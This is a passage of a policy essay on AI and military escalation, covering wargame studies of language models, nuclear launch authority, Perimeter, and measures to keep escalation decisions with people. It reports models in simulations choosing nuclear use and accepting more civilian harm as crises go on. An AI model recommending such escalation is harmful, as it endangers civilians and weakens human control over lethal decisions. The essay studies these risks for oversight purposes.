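*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after the first explosions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both of the 2024 experiments, said it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", according to The Decoder.

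Panda and Reddie also say that a game between models is evidence about models, not about how people would fight. They are right, but this limitation matters less if the question is what a model would recommend to a government that asked for its advice.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games rather than from the AI players. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them write their own moves and set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

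They ran each version only a few times, and their games lacked both the fixed aims and the menu of options in Payne's, so they can't say which difference mattered. To find out, they propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario. Both explanations could be true. A model may have learned mostly coercive moves, and may use them only when told to win.

### How much a sentence can change

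Other experiments have deliberately changed the instructions. Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running each variant ten times. With ordinary settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. When they told the model to think privately about de-escalation before each move, the score fell 57 per cent, to 2.76. The instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The model took roughly six nuclear actions over the ten runs without the instruction, and none with it.

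A model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average score by 38 per cent, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48 per cent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only about 8 per cent. Every version still became more violent over the 14 days.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature, because users can manage the risk with little effort. Their evidence comes from one small model, in a game that never measured whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country could get an excellent score by giving way to every demand. The scale is also odd, because 30 peace offers at −2 each would cancel out one nuclear attack at 60. If a sentence can cut escalation by half, a different one may double it, as League and Dawson's objective seems to have done.

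Instructions that include avoiding escalation can still make a model more willing to fire. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without the president's three priorities: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation of the crisis, in that order. With these priorities, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats and to use the AI weapon in fully automatic mode. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The models may have given most weight to the first two priorities, which a commander can serve by shooting early. A human adviser might have asked the president what to do when the priorities conflicted.

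Models' choices also depend on which country they are advising. In otherwise identical situations in the nuclear benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. In an earlier study led by Jensen, which did not focus on nuclear weapons, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Some of these differences may be sensible, since countries have different doctrines, and in a follow-up test a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

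Models often answer the same escalation question differently when it is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, in the same words but with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 per cent. Greater consistency did not mean greater caution, since Gemini also chose nuclear use most often.

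An officer who asks such a model a question once sees only one of the answers it might give. Asking five times would show the range with little extra effort, but would not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. League and Dawson warn that repeating a biased test gives a precise but inaccurate result. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what was happening in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing the historical record.

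### From a chat model to a command post

These experiments provide very little evidence about the weapons in the previous sections. A ship's gun or a drone looking for rocket launchers fires without assessing its government's reputation, and it can start a clash without the pages of strategic reasoning in Payne's study. A language model is more likely to affect escalation at the headquarters that writes the plan or recommends the next round of strikes.

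At that level, the models in the experiments chose alone, and nobody measured whether their advice would have changed a president's mind. Automation bias gives some reason to worry, and so does the gradual way advice can shift. Across 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, Drinkall found that the models accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. The average score for the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. A commander who compared each day's recommendations only with the previous day's might not notice the increase.

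The models also lacked options that advisers routinely use. In the nuclear benchmark, they could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, for example by proposing diplomacy with force held in reserve.

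The games therefore give no reliable estimate of how often a model would recommend escalation in a real crisis. They do show that this depends heavily on which model people choose, what aim they give it, which options they list and whether they set a deadline. In most organisations, technical staff or a contractor would make those choices, probably long before a crisis. An instruction to settle a dispute "on our terms" may look routine to the person who types it, but in League and Dawson's games it came just before the only nuclear war. A minister who wants to decide whether a conflict grows would need to read that instruction as carefully as the model's advice.

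## Pressure on nuclear decisions

Several governments have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Even if a government keeps that promise, a fast conventional war could damage its forces and leave its leader only a few minutes to decide how to respond to a warning produced by software.

According to Whitlark (2019), the US president consults the defence secretary, the head of US Strategic Command and any regional commanders involved, then decides alone whether to use nuclear weapons, and can launch within minutes of first considering it. Nobody can recall or abort a nuclear missile after launch, according to NTI's *Nuclear Use Authority*, so any mistake has to be caught in those minutes.

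### Launch on warning and pre-delegation

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the first warhead lands. It appeals to governments whose missiles sit in fixed silos and might not survive an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a report on American launch authority, lists it separately from launch under attack, a term officials generally use for a response to a confirmed attack, though usage varies.

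Suppose officers need eight minutes to assess a warning and brief the leader, and seven more to send the order and get the missiles clear of their silos. If the enemy's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the leader has 15 minutes to decide. If they come from a submarine near the coast and take 12 minutes, the leader has no time to decide.

Pre-delegation is the nuclear form of delegation in advance. A leader authorises commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking again, usually if the capital has been destroyed or they cannot contact it. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this kind of authority in the late 1950s, in case a Soviet attack killed him or cut his communications.

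Fast conventional attacks can make launch on warning and advance delegation of launch authority more attractive. If an enemy's drones and missiles destroy most of a country's air defences in two hours, its leaders may fear losing their nuclear missiles or their communications by evening. They can prepare to launch the missiles on warning of an attack, before they are destroyed on the ground, and authorise commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. The enemy may then see launchers leaving their bases and conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

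Pre-delegation is especially risky in a war with heavy jamming and cyber attacks, because commanders will often lose contact with a capital that is safe. If ten commanders each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a broken link for the destruction of the government, the chance that at least one will make that mistake is nearly 10 per cent.

Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that fear of machine-speed defeat could push states towards both policies. Hurried leaders also tend to rely on intuition. But he points out that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, and that a country can lose a conventional battle quickly and still have a working nuclear deterrent. A leader whose submarines are safe at sea can wait. The pressure is much greater if the conventional attack also threatens the nuclear forces, which can happen even if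 the attacker doesn't intend it.

### Command and warning systems with two jobs

Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A radar that watches for nuclear missiles may also help to shoot down conventional ones, and the same satellites may carry orders to an infantry brigade and a missile regiment. An attacker can have a good reason to destroy such a system in a conventional war. But the defender sees only that it is losing its ability to detect or respond to a nuclear attack, and may take this for the first step of a nuclear strike. Horowitz acknowledges that these mixed command systems weaken his case that conventional defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence.

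Russia and the United States have both treated attacks on their nuclear forces or supporting systems as possible grounds for nuclear use. Russia's published 2020 nuclear policy lists attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. US policy, set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, mentions non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems.

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Ukraine was fighting a conventional war and had no nuclear weapons, but the radar was part of the network that would warn Moscow of an American attack. American officials told Ukraine they were worried. A year later, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed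 to a ceasefire the same day.

Neither attack led to nuclear use, so a strike near a nuclear command or warning system does not automatically cause a nuclear crisis. But people chose both targets, and the damage was limited. Russia still had other radars and satellites, and its leaders had time to consider who had attacked and why.

Autonomous weapons could remove some of these advantages. Suppose a country has eight warning radars and an enemy orders drones to destroy every long-range radar in a region. If the drones hit three of the eight within ten minutes, the defender loses much of its view in one direction when it most wants to know whether missiles are coming. The attacker could exclude large fixed radars from the target list because their positions are well known, but a mobile command post may look like any other group of trucks and aerials.

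### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a long-range missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

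Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He later said that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he did not fully trust the new system. He also cited the ground radars, which had detected nothing, although the missiles would not yet have been in their view. He was far from certain, and could be sure only when no missiles arrived. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

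Horowitz probably overstates the danger in writing that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Petrov could not launch anything, and the officers and political leaders above him could have waited for radar data. The Russian government has since said that a warning from one system would never have been enough. Still, those leaders feared a surprise attack, and a report from Petrov that the missiles were real would have used up some of the few minutes they had to decide and made it harder to wait.

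Petrov was able to keep a false alarm from escalating because he knew something about nuclear strategy that the software did not take into account. A false alarm showing 300 missiles would have removed his best reason for doubt. The United States had an alarm of that kind on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario ran by mistake on its warning computers and displayed a large Soviet attack. Officers did not need Petrov's intuition because they could check the warning against an independent source. They contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

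An officer in the loop who has no independent way to check a warning, or no reason to doubt it, may pass the machine's mistake up the chain of command. The officer may also be afraid to disagree. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm.

### Perimeter and automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. The system went into service in the mid-1980s. In the best-known account, which the journalist Nicholas Thompson published in Wired in 2009, Perimeter normally lay dormant and worked as follows:

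1. During a crisis, a senior official switched it on.
2. It used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If it detected any, it checked whether its links to the General Staff, the Soviet military's top headquarters, were still working.
4. If they were, and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, it shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders.
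5. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
6. If those officers decided to retaliate, they launched command rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system differ over who received the authority to launch and how much of the process was automatic. Horowitz says that in most of them the system first notified the General Staff, and if nobody responded, it transferred authority to local commanders and fired the communication rockets. In some descriptions, no human makes a decision after a leader has switched the system on. By several accounts, Soviet designers proposed a fully automatic version and the leadership rejected it. Accounts also differ over whether the complete system was ever deployed, although the commander of Russia's missile forces said in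 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

The disagreement matters because it determines whether a person would still have decided to retaliate. If officers in the bunker had to choose, Perimeter was an extreme form of pre-delegation, but if the rockets could launch without their decision, a leader who switched it on had handed retaliation to a machine.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that it also made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country would retaliate even if the warning was real and he died. This argument is serious because Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions. A false alarm like Petrov's could not have set it off by itself, but could lead a government that plans to launch on warning to fire its missiles.

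The safeguard is weaker in a war that has already involved a few nuclear explosions. The sensors would then correctly detect nuclear strikes on the country, and a cyber attack or a cut cable could meet the other condition by breaking the links to headquarters. The officers in the bunker would have very little evidence that their government had survived. Petrov could doubt his system because an attack with only five missiles made no sense, but these officers would struggle to tell whether the capital was silent because everyone there was dead or because a relay station had failed.

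Perimeter also did little to deter the United States, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Its main benefit was therefore that it made Soviet leaders more willing to wait.

The United States automated less of the decision. According to Horowitz, a person had to activate its Emergency Action Message system, which then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. With this kind of automation, a person still decides whether to give the order, but faster delivery leaves less time for anyone to notice that the order is a mistake.

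### Could AI make warnings safer?

Earlier detection could give leaders more time if they have an independent way to check the warning. Software might also detect a faulty sensor or flag a supposed missile whose flight path resembles a research rocket's. Tired or badly trained people make mistakes too, so keeping software out of the warning system has its own dangers.

Such software is hard to test because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to learn from. Its designers would have to train it on simulations, which can leave out problems that would occur in reality. An enemy, or a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight, might also tamper with the training data or feed false signals to the sensors.

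How software combines evidence may matter more than how fast it works. Suppose satellites and ground radars each produce one false alarm a month, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If their errors are independent, the false alarms will overlap only about once in 180 years. But suppose one program interprets both sets of data, and in one of every hundred false satellite alarms it makes the same mistake about the radar data. False alarms from both systems will then coincide about once every eight years, and officers would still see two confirmations on their screens.

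Several advisers may also not be giving independent advice. The defence secretary and the head of Strategic Command might both tell a president that an attack is under way because both have read the same automated assessment. The president would still make the decision, but the advisers would have added almost nothing to that assessment. Software that proposes responses could further narrow the president's options. In simulated crises, how readily language models used nuclear weapons has varied greatly with the rules and aims people gave them.

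The history of false alarms supports a limited use of AI. After 1983, Soviet engineers reduced false alarms caused by sunlight by comparing Oko data with data from a satellite in a different orbit, which gave them a second view of the same place. AI could similarly use data from separate sensors to look for reasons to doubt an alarm. This could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch without giving AI the power to declare an attack.

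Software that can cancel a warning could still wrongly dismiss a real attack. A country with submarines at sea could retaliate later despite the mistake. A country that kept all its missiles at two bases might lose them all, so its leaders would be much less willing to let software cancel a warning.

### Second-strike confidence

Horowitz's argument centres on how confident states are in their second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Confident states have little to gain from risky automation, because they can retaliate without it. States that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike have more reason to accept the risk of an accident in return for speed.

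This confidence depends heavily on the size of the arsenal. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each mobile missile launcher, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of destroying all of a country's launchers is about 60 per cent if there are ten, but only about 0.6 per cent if there are 100.

A system that retaliates automatically can look sensible to one government and reckless to another. Suppose a vulnerable state believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will try a first strike during a crisis. Automatic retaliation would deter that strike but have a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake. The state's leaders would think automation cut the risk of nuclear war from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A state with many submarines might put the chance of a first strike at 0.1 per cent, so the same system would raise its risk about tenfold. The benefit also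 depends on the rival knowing about the system and believing it works.

American choices fit this argument. The United States has a large submarine force, and senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear decisions. In 2016, while the Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board because of the aircraft's nuclear role.

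Fear of losing its second strike does not easily explain why Russia is developing the underwater drone Poseidon, since it already has submarines, mobile missiles and one of the world's two largest arsenals. The sense of conventional weakness that Horowitz cites may make Russia depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, but that is a different motive. When President Putin presented Poseidon in 2018, he described Russia's new weapons as an answer to American missile defences. This reason is closer to a fear of losing the second strike, because a retaliatory force has to reach its target as well as survive. If missile defence is the motive, Golden Dome could give Russia a further reason to build such weapons, even if the shield would not work well against a large attack.

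In October 2025 Putin said that Russia had tested its Poseidon underwater drone, but it is unclear how much the drone would decide for itself. Even if a person ordered every launch, they could lose control of the drone afterwards, because it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 km at 100 km/h and would be very difficult to reach by radio under water. If two governments agreed a truce on the second day, they might be unable to stop the drone. Horowitz describes an alternative in which the drone waits near an enemy coast for years, which would require even more trust in its software and communications.

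North Korea seems to fit the prediction better. It has a small arsenal and reason to fear an attack on its leaders. Under a law it passed in September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The law does not describe a machine that launches the missiles, and "automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers, which would be pre-delegation. The same law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, so he apparently wants to keep tight control while he is alive and guarantee retaliation if he is killed.

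Pakistan is vulnerable too, since India has much larger conventional forces, and the strike on Nur Khan came close to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. Outside analysts worry that Pakistan would have to pre-delegate authority to fire its short-range nuclear missiles, because Indian troops could overrun the launchers before an order arrived. Pakistani officials say that a central authority keeps control at all times. There is no good public evidence that Pakistan has automated warning or launch, so its case shows at most that a vulnerable state has a motive to automate them. Horowitz says only that North Korea and Pakistan "might be relatively more tempted" and treats the question as unsettled.

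These four countries also differ in their politics. An autocrat who distrusts his officers may want fewer people between himself and a launch, however confident he is in his ability to strike back. That distrust could explain Russia and North Korea, and Horowitz recognises this by treating regime type as a separate influence. The argument is plausible, but four cases are too few to show how much of the temptation comes from vulnerability.

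AI may also change how confident states are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Drones could follow mobile launchers, and sensors on the sea floor could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Horowitz doubts that this will soon make a disarming strike practical. A launcher driving at 50 km/h could be 17 km away by the time a missile arrived 20 minutes later, and an attacker would have to find nearly all the launchers at once. Small underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate. These are good objections to the claim that nuclear forces will soon be easy to find, but they are less reassuring for a country with ten launchers and armed drones already overhead. Its leaders might automate out of fear before the tracking technology was good enough to justify it.

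### What governments have promised

The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 has the broadest wording. It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" appears to extend the commitment beyond launch to warning and advice, although an officer who approves an automated assessment without checking it could arguably satisfy the rule. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a similar commitment the same year in a joint paper for a nuclear non-proliferation conference.

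The agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves each country free to use AI for warning, targeting or advice. It includes no way to check compliance, and Russia was not part of it.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 about the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems, not just of the launch itself. But it does not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

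American law is weaker than the 2022 review. In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed an amendment that would have made the review's "human in the loop" wording statutory policy, but it was left on the table (Congressional Record, 2024). Congress instead enacted a weaker statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The provision supports the use of AI in early-warning networks and does not require a person to check its reports.

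Members of Congress proposed firmer rules in 2026. In March, Senator Slotkin's office described a ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons (*AI Guardrails Act*, 2026). Its reason was that some decisions should stay with people however well AI performs. In June, Senator Gillibrand introduced a bill with a similar ban, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Responsible Statecraft reported that she also planned to offer parts of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence act.

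The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of that act bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association notes that the draft leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Software could therefore still help choose which city or missile base a president considered attacking. It is less clear whether using AI to recommend a launch would count as using it "for" the decision.

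By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence act, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The nuclear clause, like the committee's other AI rules, had not become law by 8 December.

| Commitment | What it covers | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
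| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing presidential decisions | Policy that a president can replace |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement with no inspections |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Nuclear safeguards and human action in carrying out orders | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Command systems that use AI | Not binding |
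| Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not law |

None of these commitments limits the speed of a conventional war or stops an autonomous drone from destroying a warning radar. They are still useful, because a ban on automatic launch would remove the most direct way for a software error to start a nuclear war. Horowitz suggests that more countries could agree to such a ban, but expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike to be less willing to sign, since they may value automatic retaliation more than they fear an accident.

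## Measures to keep the choice of escalation with people

Conventional fighting can push a leader towards launching nuclear weapons, and promises about nuclear launch do not limit that fighting. Limiting it requires rules on where autonomous weapons may go, what they may fire at and how long they may operate. A state can adopt some of these rules alone, but others need a rival's agreement.

### Keeping forces apart

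The simplest measure is to keep opposing autonomous weapons out of each other's range. Distance gives people more time and makes it harder for the machines to trigger each other, even when the software is wrong. An opponent can also verify the distance, because radar and satellites show where a fleet is, though not how its weapons are set.

A fleet that stands back learns less about its opponent and cannot easily block a strait or protect merchant ships on the far side. Standing back also works only if the opponent leaves the gap open, because a fleet that keeps withdrawing as its opponent advances gives up the waters it came to hold. The fleet could instead post crewed ships in front of its autonomous boats, so that officers at the front could judge whether the opponent was attacking or only testing them. But this puts sailors at risk, which is a large part of what navies hope to avoid by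 buying uncrewed boats.

### Automatic defence without automatic counter-attack

Under a defence-only rule, software may shoot down a missile or drone approaching a ship, since that decision has to be made in seconds. An attack on whatever launched the weapon could widen the war, so only a person may order one.

The launcher can keep firing while people decide whether to approve a counter-attack. Suppose it fires one missile a minute at a ship that has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. If approval takes five minutes, five more missiles arrive, and there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one hits. If approval takes one minute, the chance is 10 per cent. A government can shorten the delay by letting captains decide whether to attack launchers at sea and reserving decisions about attacks on land for itself.

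A state can follow this rule whatever its rival does, because its ships can still defend themselves. But a rival that counter-attacks automatically will shoot sooner, which matters most to a ship with weak defences or few interceptors.

### Two fleets and a false alarm

Suppose fleets from States A and B face each other near disputed islands. Each fleet has crewed ships surrounded by armed uncrewed boats. The boats carry interceptors with a range of 10 km and anti-ship missiles that fly at 300 metres per second. At 02:00 one of A's boats misclassifies a radar echo from the waves as a missile launched by B.

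| Distance and rules | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 2 km apart, both may counter-attack automatically | A's boat fires at the nearest of B's boats. Its missile arrives in about 7 seconds, and B's boats fire back. |
| 2 km apart, both defence-only | A's boat fires an interceptor at a missile that isn't there. The interceptor flies on towards B's boats, which fire their own interceptors at it, and some of those fly on towards A. |
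| 40 km apart, both defence-only | A's interceptor falls into the sea at least 30 km short of B's fleet. B's weapons do not fire. |
| 40 km apart, A defence-only, B may counter-attack | B's software treats A's launch as an attack and fires a missile, which takes 100 seconds to come within reach of A's interceptors. |

At 2 km the defence-only rule is not enough, because an interceptor heading towards B looks like an attack. Distance alone is not enough either, because two fleets 40 km apart that replied automatically to each other's launches could fire off their missiles in about a minute, before the first one landed. With both measures in place, the only loss from the false alarm is one of A's interceptors.

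If only A adopts these measures, the exchange can still escalate. A's boats fire interceptors at B's missile, and B's software may classify those launches as new attacks and fire again. But each round takes at least 100 seconds, and nobody is hit in the first round, so A's commander has time to radio B's commander that the first shot was a mistake. B's commander has some reason to believe this, having watched A's interceptor come down 30 km away.

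Two fleets cannot always keep 40 km apart. The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 km wide at its narrowest, so fleets on opposite sides would have to shorten the reach of their automatic defences instead, and accept less time for each interception.

### Fresh authority at named thresholds

A state can also list the attacks that need new approval from a particular official, such as the first strike on another country's territory, on a crewed warship or on a missile-warning radar. This threshold rule limits the authority that commanders give in advance. It also makes approval more than a formality, because a minister who gets three requests a day can think hard about each one, which an officer who approves 300 attacks a day cannot do. The rule leaves the decision to someone who knows what the government wants from the war, whereas the five-second pause that ARI proposes gives an operator time to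 look at the target.

Requiring a minister's approval for certain attacks delays them, and an opponent may exploit the delay. If country B learns that country A's drones need this approval to hit anything within 10 km of a warning radar, B can park its rocket launchers there. A can still approve attacks on them, knowing the risk, so the rule doesn't depend on B adopting it too. However, the rule cannot cover a threshold that nobody foresaw, such as the arrival of a third country's launchers in a war zone.

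### Weapons that expire or return

An expiry rule requires a weapon to become harmless or return home when its time runs out or it loses contact with its operators. This limits how long an old order can keep causing attacks and helps a truce take hold. Directive 3000.09 already limits American weapons in a similar way, by time and area.

States have accepted expiry rules for unsupervised weapons before. A Hague convention of 1907 requires floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Rules agreed in 1996 require most anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days.

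A drone that has to return has less time to search. With four hours of fuel and a search area an hour away, it could search for three hours on a one-way mission but only two if it had to come back. Jamming is a bigger problem, because it would send the drones home. A could let them continue against targets that a person had already approved, but they still could not attack anything new.

Armies in Ukraine, where jamming is heavy, are therefore unlikely to accept such a rule. It suits a crisis better than a war, because before fighting starts, one unwanted attack could do far more harm than a few abandoned patrols.

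### Hotlines, notice and markings

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the Arab-Israeli war. Altmann and Sauer count the hotline and the long flight times of bombers and missiles among the things that allowed people to reconsider during the Cold War.

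A hotline barely reduces a force's ability to fight, but it is useless if the other side will not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Leaders are also too slow for an exchange that takes seconds. In the fleet example, the two commanders would need a direct radio link to talk quickly enough. A coded message between machines would be faster still, but if a fleet obeyed it automatically, its opponent could use it to switch off the fleet's weapons.

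Advance notice of exercises and launches makes them less likely to be mistaken for an attack, but only if it reaches the people watching for one. Norway told Russia beforehand about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the Russian radar crews were not told, and their alarm reached President Yeltsin. With automated defences, somebody would also have to enter the notice into the software. A state can use notice as cover for an attack, as Russia did when it announced exercises in Belarus before invading Ukraine in 2022.

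A state could fit its autonomous boats with a special light or have them broadcast a code, so that an opponent would know no one is aboard. Officers who saw such a boat swerve towards them would then consider a software fault before they assumed an attack. A state would benefit even if it did this alone, since its own boats would be misread less often. But the signal reveals the boat's position, and both sides would probably turn it off in a war. A state could also send a remotely controlled boat to attack under the autonomous marking, then blame the software.

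Agreed behaviour is harder to fake than a light. If a state agreed that its autonomous boats would never turn towards a warship less than 5 km away, an opponent could check by watching them for months. A record of compliance would be reassuring in a crisis, although a state planning a surprise attack could comply until the day it struck.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which rivals would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. He models it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after their ships had often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days.

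The agreement doesn't limit the number or type of ships. Ships following the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. The navies give each other three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger shipping. Their officers also meet every year to review complaints without politicians.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea seems to have worked fairly well. John Lehman, then the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. In October 1973, a year after the signing, large American and Soviet fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war, and neither fired. Relations between the two governments had also improved by then, so the agreement was not the only cause.

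The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement has not restrained a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. In 2016 Russian jets flew within about 10 metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic. The model has also worked poorly elsewhere. The United States and China set up similar talks in 1998, but China suspended them in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. They resumed only in 2024. Horowitz wants to build on that dialogue, which would give an agreement on autonomous weapons an existing forum but also expose it to the next dispute over Taiwan.

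The 1972 text does not cover autonomous craft, because it defines aircraft as manned and warships as having a crew. In March 2023, according to the US military, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone, which its operators had to bring down in the Black Sea. A new agreement would need to cover such encounters. It would also need to put numbers on some of what the old one leaves to judgement, such as a safe distance in rough weather, because software needs a figure or a formula where a captain can decide.

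Captains also had a personal reason to follow the rules, because their own crews could die in a collision. That reason is missing when software steers the boat. But a navy that accepts a complaint about one autonomous boat can change the software on all of them, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of captains. Such complaints could be handled at the annual meeting, but to describe a fault, officers would have to reveal something about how their weapons behave, which an opponent could use against them.

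### Checking a setting nobody can see

None of these agreements lets a state confirm that its rival's weapons are waiting for a person to decide. Arms control has usually relied on physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. There is no equivalent measurement for autonomy, which Altmann and Sauer say may be just a checkbox setting on an operator's screen. They doubt that any state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

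One proposal is to investigate attacks after they happen. Every relevant weapon would carry a "glass box", a secure recorder that stores all the sensor and control data passing between the weapon and its operators. If another state suspected an illegal autonomous attack, it could ask for the records, and the accused state would give them in encrypted form to an international monitoring body.

To make tampering detectable, the recorder could calculate a short code from each day's data and send it to the monitors straight away. Changing the data later would produce a different code. The monitors could hold the codes for years without learning anything about the weapon, and would see the data only in an investigation. This would reveal later edits, but not false data fed to the recorder from the start.

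Random checks could reveal a pattern of unapproved attacks. Suppose a state says that a person approves every attack, but 5 per cent of its attacks have no approval. If the monitors pick 60 attacks at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be unapproved. The records would also show how long each operator looked at a target before approving the attack. Approvals made in half a second would embarrass a state even if it had technically kept its promise.

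Records cannot stop a clash that lasts 30 seconds, but they could help leaders decide what to do next if both sides had agreed on the format and could exchange the relevant minutes of data within hours. Doing so that quickly would be difficult. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings on the flash crash, and after a clash at sea many recorders would have sunk. A state that had fired first on purpose would also have strong reason to refuse, although the other side could learn something from the refusal.

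### The UN talks of November 2026

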